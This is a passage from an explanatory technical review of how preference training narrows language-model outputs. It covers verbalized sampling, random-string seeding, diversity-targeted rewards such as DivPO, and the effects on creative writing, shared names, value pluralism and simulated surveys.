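Zhang and colleagues did compare their prompt with a plain request for a list. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

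| Task | One response at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, so the request for probabilities seems to matter for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 100 answers, coverage was 92% with a plain request for all the answers and 89% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

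Verbalized sampling can also lower quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that a judge's average score fell from 90.6 with direct prompting to 83.2 with verbalized sampling for GPT-5-nano, and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues also found drops in quality, mainly in smaller models. Having larger models reason before writing the list removed the problem.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

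Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied sampling tasks where the correct distribution is known. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, and 94.3% of the calls returned the same number. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, every call returned A. Every call returned B when they swapped the percentages, so the model evidently used the percentages to pick the more likely option.

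In the 70/30 case, the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B was 14.75 nats. A gap of $g$ nats gives odds of $e^{g/T}$ to one at sampling temperature $T$. For a gap of 14 nats:

- At a temperature of 1, the odds are $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million to one.
- At a temperature of 2, the maximum that the API allows, they are $e^{7}$, or about 1,100 to one.

The target odds are only 2.3 to one. Reaching them from a gap of 14.75 nats would take a temperature of about 17, which would make ordinary text unreadable. The uniform draw can't have had such a wide gap, because the other four numbers appeared in almost 6% of calls. That frequency implies a gap of roughly 3 to 4 nats.

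GPT-4o matched target distributions much more closely when Jang and colleagues asked for 20 draws in one call, or for the probabilities themselves, than when they asked for a single draw. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. Across five targets, the error averaged 0.03 for both the 20-draw and probability requests, and between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of requesting a single draw.

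That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt stated the target and the model only had to copy it. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is stronger evidence, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. GPT-4o's average error against real survey results was 0.22 when it described how Americans would answer, and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people, one call at a time. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that most general-purpose models describe human behaviour more accurately than they simulate it.

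Jang and colleagues found that the items in the lists of 20 came in almost the same order in every call, and that for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. The model was building a sequence with the right proportions, so the lists were not really samples either. Verbalized sampling could have the same weakness, with variety inside each list but little between lists. For a short set of options, an easy workaround is to ask the model for the probabilities and then draw with an ordinary random number generator.

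Models differ widely in how badly they sample. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%.

Base models are usually better at sampling randomly on request. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for a random digit and read the probabilities they assigned. Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit, while its base model put less than 14% on any. Temperatures as high as 10 didn't make the trained model's draws match the target, and they often broke the answer format. In OLMo 2, Jang and colleagues found that the sampling error rose at every training stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

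### Drawing from a random string

A model can also produce its own randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then use that string to choose an answer. The models they tested often added up the characters' numerical codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For a coin flip, an even total could mean heads and an odd total tails.

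This works because small biases cancel out over many characters. If each character independently has a 60% chance of an odd code, the sum of five codes is odd 50.02% of the time. If the chance is 90%, 20 characters still bring the split to about 50.6/49.4. The sampler makes a random choice at every character, so the string contains far more randomness than a one-word answer.

Misaki and Akiba at Sakana AI asked DeepSeek-R1 to play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. Their prompt reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's choices and the target distribution from 0.050 to 0.004, close to the 0.003 of a real random number generator. Smaller models often fail because they make arithmetic mistakes. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can also turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from a given distribution.

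The string also helps with open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, eight responses from DeepSeek-R1 contained an average of 6.2 distinct answers, compared with 4.7 from a prompt that only asked for diversity and 5.6 from that prompt at a higher temperature. In most cases the model first listed some candidates in its reasoning and used the string to pick one. For creative tasks it more often wrote a template and used the string to fill in each part. Using the string can improve how the model selects among the options it generates, but it doesn't widen a narrow list of options.

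### Training the draw to match the description

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, change the training reward instead. An ordinary reward scores each response separately, whereas theirs depends on how often the other responses in the group gave the same outcome:

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the outcome of response $i$, $q(x_i)$ is its target probability, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the fraction of the other responses with the same outcome. Suppose the model flips a fair coin 64 times and gets 48 heads. Each head scores −0.49 and each tail scores +0.52, so training makes tails more likely. Giving every response in the group the same score would provide no training signal, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

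They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets, such as biased coins and binomial distributions, then tested it on five families of distributions it had not seen in training. The error in the table is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.

| Method | Median error | MMLU | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
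| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| The new reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward removed 36% of the error on these unfamiliar distributions with almost no loss of other abilities, which supervised training seriously damaged. Verbalized sampling did poorly because a model this small generates inaccurate probabilities.

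In a further experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on coloured balls drawn from urns and on opinion surveys, with the probabilities stated in the prompt. They then tested it without the stated probabilities, so it had to infer them from the urn's contents or the respondent's country. The error still fell by 56–69%. Since training had never rewarded the model for inferring probabilities, it probably had much of that knowledge already and had learned to use it when sampling answers. Its MMLU score fell by 2.1 points in this experiment.

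### What it means for the loss to be in the weights

These results seem to conflict with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at inference time alone can't address it. Their test with reasoning turned off supports the claim about the weights, but the claim about inference is too broad, because they still asked for one answer per call. Verbalized sampling and random strings change the request. The same weights can give a narrow distribution for "tell me a joke" and a wide one for "tell me five jokes with their probabilities".

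The change that instruction tuning makes to the weights can also be partly reversed. Jang and colleagues calculated this change for Qwen2.5 and added different fractions of it to the base model. The sampling error rose gradually, from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.29 with half and 0.46 with all of it.

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced a block of layers in an aligned model with the same layers from its base model (layers 12 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B). They tested different blocks and chose the one whose replacement gave the most varied random digits and letters while the model still followed the instructions. The hybrid models gave more varied stories, factual answers and solutions to mathematics problems, with little loss of quality.

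This suggests that a limited part of the network causes much of the narrowing and that the other layers can still support varied output. But the method restores weights from the base model, so it doesn't show that the aligned model had kept the variety by itself. People who can only access a model through an API also can't use the method.

### Telling recovered variety from new variety

The 66.8% figure for verbalized sampling compares amounts of diversity. A model that had replaced fifty of its base model's plots with new ones could get the same score as one that had recovered the originals. New plots may be just as good for someone who wants story ideas, but simulating a population requires the right answers in the right proportions.

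Zhang and colleagues have come closest to testing recovery, in a small experiment that asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give their probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. But a model that knows which states are large and famous could give sensible probabilities without recovering its pretraining distribution.

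A better test would use a model family with a published base model. Researchers would collect thousands of the base model's answers to a prompt, discard the bad ones and sort the rest into kinds. They would identify the kinds that the aligned model no longer gives when asked directly, and count how many return under verbalized sampling and how often. Kinds that the base model never produced would count as new. The researchers would need a second batch of base answers as a control, because a kind with a probability of 0.1% is missing from a sample of 1,000 answers about 37% of the time.

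Even then, an aligned model might invent a plot that the base model also happened to use. To rule this out, researchers could teach a base model something that nobody could guess, such as twenty made-up names that parents on a fictional island choose in fixed, uneven proportions. They would then run preference training that favours the most common name until the model gives only that name when asked directly for one, and then ask it for the full distribution.

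If the model produced the other nineteen names in the proportions it was taught, preference training had only hidden the variety. If it produced plausible names that it wasn't taught, it was inventing variety rather than recovering it. If it produced the taught names in the wrong proportions, preference training had kept the options but lost their frequencies. Repeating the experiment at several values of $\beta$ would show whether a lower KL coefficient erases more of what the base model learned or only makes it harder to recover.

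## Effects on creative writing and on the range of opinions expressed

Narrow output does little harm when a question has one right answer. It matters more in creative work, where readers value novelty, and on contested questions, where any single answer omits some people's views.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with two aligned versions, Meta's own and Tülu 3. The models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared random pairs from a set of 15 poems, five per model, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The table shows how many topics each model wrote the top-ranked poem for.

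| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's aligned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would have about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, even with only 20 poems per model. But original poems aren't necessarily good. The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine, receptors and synapses, and its poems ranked lowest for preference, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15.

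The raters' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favour pleasant poems but learn almost nothing about originality. Lowering $\beta$ would then make the poems more reliably pleasant.

Predictability can also directly hurt a model's performance. West and Potts had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that had access to their probabilities and always searched the spot they were most likely to choose. A player hiding at random would escape about 85% of the time. The 70B base model escaped 76% of the time, while the Tülu version escaped 53% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 35% after DPO.

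### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies also give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from 25 models. They measured how close the answers were in meaning by cosine similarity, which is near 1 for texts that mean almost the same thing.

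Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a range of phone cases.

A low $\beta$ can make one model repeat itself, but it makes two models agree only when their raters have similar preferences. Suppose two companies each train a model that is initially equally likely to compare time to a river or a thief. If 60% of the raters at both companies prefer the river, the trained models choose the same metaphor 52% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. If 60% of the raters at one company prefer the thief instead, the models agree 48% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and only 3% at $\beta = 0.1$.

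A low $\beta$ makes models more alike only if something already pushes them in the same direction. That could be similar pretraining text, raters with similar tastes, or demonstrations written by the same teacher models. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but didn't test either.

Researchers disagree about how alike the models are. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. By that standard, answers from two models with a similarity of 0.71 may have little in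 common beyond the topic.

Some convergence remains after this correction. Among the different-idea pairs, 20–32% had a similarity above 0.8. The share was 61% in Jiang and colleagues' data, even with a sampler meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which models asked for a metaphor about time give answers that form two visible groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, and weaving in only 3%. In 750 new answers from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 81% mentioned a river. The description of two groups was wrong, and models from different companies agreed on this prompt even more than it suggested.

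The prompt isn't typical, however. Time drew some of the least varied responses of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can tell how much of the agreement is a fault of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

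The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% when they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### The same names in story after story

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include the same five pictured items. The main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, which is easier to measure than how often ideas repeat.

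That chance averaged 7.3%, the same as if a model chose evenly among 14 names. It was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, equivalent to about five names, and 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano, equivalent to 26. These figures measure repetition within a model, but the models' choices also showed some overlap. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Other names were common in only one model, such as Tiber in Gemma's English stories.

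Birth registers provide a human comparison, although novelists don't name characters the way parents name children. Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French register, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of the births.

Telling each model to avoid its 20 most common names cut the chance of a shared name by roughly three-quarters. According to the study, lists of names to avoid only displace the repetition. That seems too harsh given the drop, but the models did start repeating new names. Gemma began using Hemlock, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, used Zorvath 78 times. In the English stories, the share of characters with real first names fell from 52% to 20%.

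The most effective method tracked names across stories. The model wrote each story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program then rejected sets containing names the model had overused. The method cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, and most of the improvement came from the steps before rejection.

Three readers, including one of the study's authors, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They showed no significant preference against the new names. But the stories remained almost as similar in meaning as before, so making the names more varied did little to vary the plots.

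### People writing with a model's help

If many writers use the same narrow model, their work may become more alike even if they write separately. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 professional writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote a third alone, a third with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback.

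The writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions, and each model contributed roughly a third of the text. Padmakumar and He summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured its word overlap with other essays on the same topic.

| Condition | Average overlap | Distinct key points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.154 | 94% |
| With GPT-3 | 0.158 | 93% |
| With InstructGPT | 0.166 | 88% |

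Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, by about 8%. The text that people typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the model's contributions caused the change. The last column depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, but InstructGPT came last at every setting.

The effect is small, and the significance test probably overstates its certainty, because it treats the essays as independent even though each essay's score depends on the others in its group. The experiment also can't link the effect to $\beta$, because InstructGPT went through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. The effect could be much larger now that people can ask a model to draft the whole essay.

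These measures don't show whether the help made the essays better. Doshi and Hauser looked at both individual quality and collective variety in their 2024 *Science Advances* study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, and found that the two moved in opposite directions. *Character-Name Concentration* describes this as a social dilemma, since each user gains while the range of work as a whole shrinks.

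The later studies it cites are consistent with this but don't repeat the experiment. They compare model writing with human writing. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that human plots were seven to nine times as diverse as model plots, and Moon and colleagues (2025) found that the gap in diversity widens as more text accumulates. To show that current models still improve individual work while making the writing less varied overall, researchers would need to have some writers use a model and others work without one, then measure quality and variety in the same texts.

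### Rewarding answers that are good and rare

Most remedies for narrow preference training change the loss or its coefficients, but Lanchantin and colleagues' Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes only the preference pairs. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) therefore groups it with methods that change how the data is constructed.

For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. DivPO instead uses a threshold to pick out good and bad responses. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, responses above 7 count as good and those below 3 as bad. DivPO then uses the rarest good response as the preferred one and the most common bad response as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by the response's probability under the model, by how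 unusual its words are, or as judged by another language model.

The loss is then standard DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. When rarity means low probability, the pairs counteract raters' preference for familiar text. They act like a negative typicality weight $\omega$, which lowers the sharpening exponent $\kappa$ below 1. With a fixed set of pairs, long training could make the rare answers the most common ones. Online training avoids this by drawing new responses as the model changes, so an answer that has become common is no longer the rarest.

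Lanchantin and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and a job. Every answer in the right format had the same reward, so they chose between valid answers by rarity alone. They measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes.

| Model | Diversity | Valid answers |
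| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o gave only 38 different jobs in 10,000 answers. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between DivPO and DPO. In relative terms, DivPO was more than six times as diverse as DPO. DivPO's advantage over the starting model is probably larger than it looks, because fewer than half of that model's answers were valid, and a smaller set contains fewer repeats.

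In a second task, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, with a 6.4% drop in the reward model's score. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried several values of $\beta$ for DPO and several sampling temperatures for the starting model. At any given level of quality, DivPO's lists were at least as varied as theirs, so choosing different pairs worked better here than adjusting $\beta$.

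The gains were smaller in full stories. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list of words, the stories from DivPO lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO lists, and their quality score was 2% lower. Nobody trained a model with DivPO on the stories. A reward model judged the quality, so it is unclear how readers would rate the results.

### Opinions that raters never see

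Preference data can teach a model about a minority's views only if some of the candidate responses express them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Community Alignment dataset, tested how often candidate responses do so.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, people chose among four responses. On most requests, two responses took opposite sides on a question of values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security.

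People's choices were spread across all four combinations of these values. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quarter, which contained 41% of the human scores. Chance can't explain why every model fell on the same side, but it does exaggerate the human spread somewhat, because each person probably saw about seven requests per dimension, and with so few, someone choosing at random would often end up well away from the centre.

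When a model generated four candidates independently, a traditional answer appeared in only 15% of the sets on average. In the other 85%, raters who preferred a traditional answer couldn't express that preference. DPO learns from other differences between those candidates, such as length or tone, and no value of $\beta$ can recover the missing preference.

To remedy this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model for four responses that represent diverse values. Traditional answers then appeared in 60% of the sets, and answers emphasising security in 53%, up from 30%. Next, they had a judge model choose the responses that best expressed a particular value, and trained Llama models on those choices using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

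With independently sampled candidates, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With deliberately varied candidates, they did so in about 70–90% of comparisons. Candidates from one model asked for variety also worked much better than candidates from 21 different models. This is further evidence, independent of the disputed similarity scores, that different companies' models resemble one another.

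The same judge chose the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the models learned the judge's idea of each value, which people might not share. Each model also learned only one value at a time. If a developer pooled everyone's choices and trained a single model at a low $\beta$, the majority's values would still dominate unless the objective aimed for proportional representation. Varied candidates are necessary for learning minority preferences, but the developer still has to decide how the model should weigh those preferences.

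The resulting dataset contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that one label per pair would hide.

### Narrow answers in simulated surveys

Researchers also use language models to predict how people would answer surveys, and the predictions often vary less than real answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a Taiwanese election survey by dividing the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones. A ratio below 1 means the predictions vary too little. Three language models had ratios of 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, had a ratio of 0.72.

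A random forest is trained without raters or a KL coefficient, but its survey predictions are still narrow because the best single guess for each person is the most likely answer. If 60% of people with a certain background agree with a statement, it predicts that all of them agree. Narrow survey predictions are therefore weak evidence that preference training has removed opinions from a model. The comparison with language models is not quite even, because they also received the population's overall distribution of answers, which may have helped them preserve some spread.

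### When variety is worth a lower average

For one person choosing among drafts, which model is better depends on how many drafts they read. Suppose a narrow model's drafts score 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a varied model's drafts score 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Someone who reads one draft does better on average with the narrow model. The better of two drafts averages about 7.3 from either model, and the best of five averages 7.6 from the narrow model and 8.2 from the varied one.

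This assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that the reader can recognise the best draft. West and Potts' base model fits the pattern, since its typical poem ranked low but it wrote the readers' favourite on one of the four topics. The argument doesn't apply to a dosage calculation or a tax form, where most of the extra variety would be mistakes that the user may be unable to spot.

Someone who uses a narrow model for a single story may get a better story and never notice the repetition. The repetition harms editors, teachers and readers, who see many such stories, and writers competing with similar work. A developer who measures quality one answer at a time won't notice the repetition either, so ordinary testing will tend to favour more sharpening than is good for creative use.

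Restoring variety for everyone would help people who want several drafts but disadvantage those who read only one answer. It makes more sense to offer variety where people want several drafts, through a separate mode or by generating a set of different options. A model that expresses a narrow range of opinions disadvantages the people whose views it leaves out. Offering variety only on request helps them less, because users who don't know that a view is missing have no reason to ask for it.
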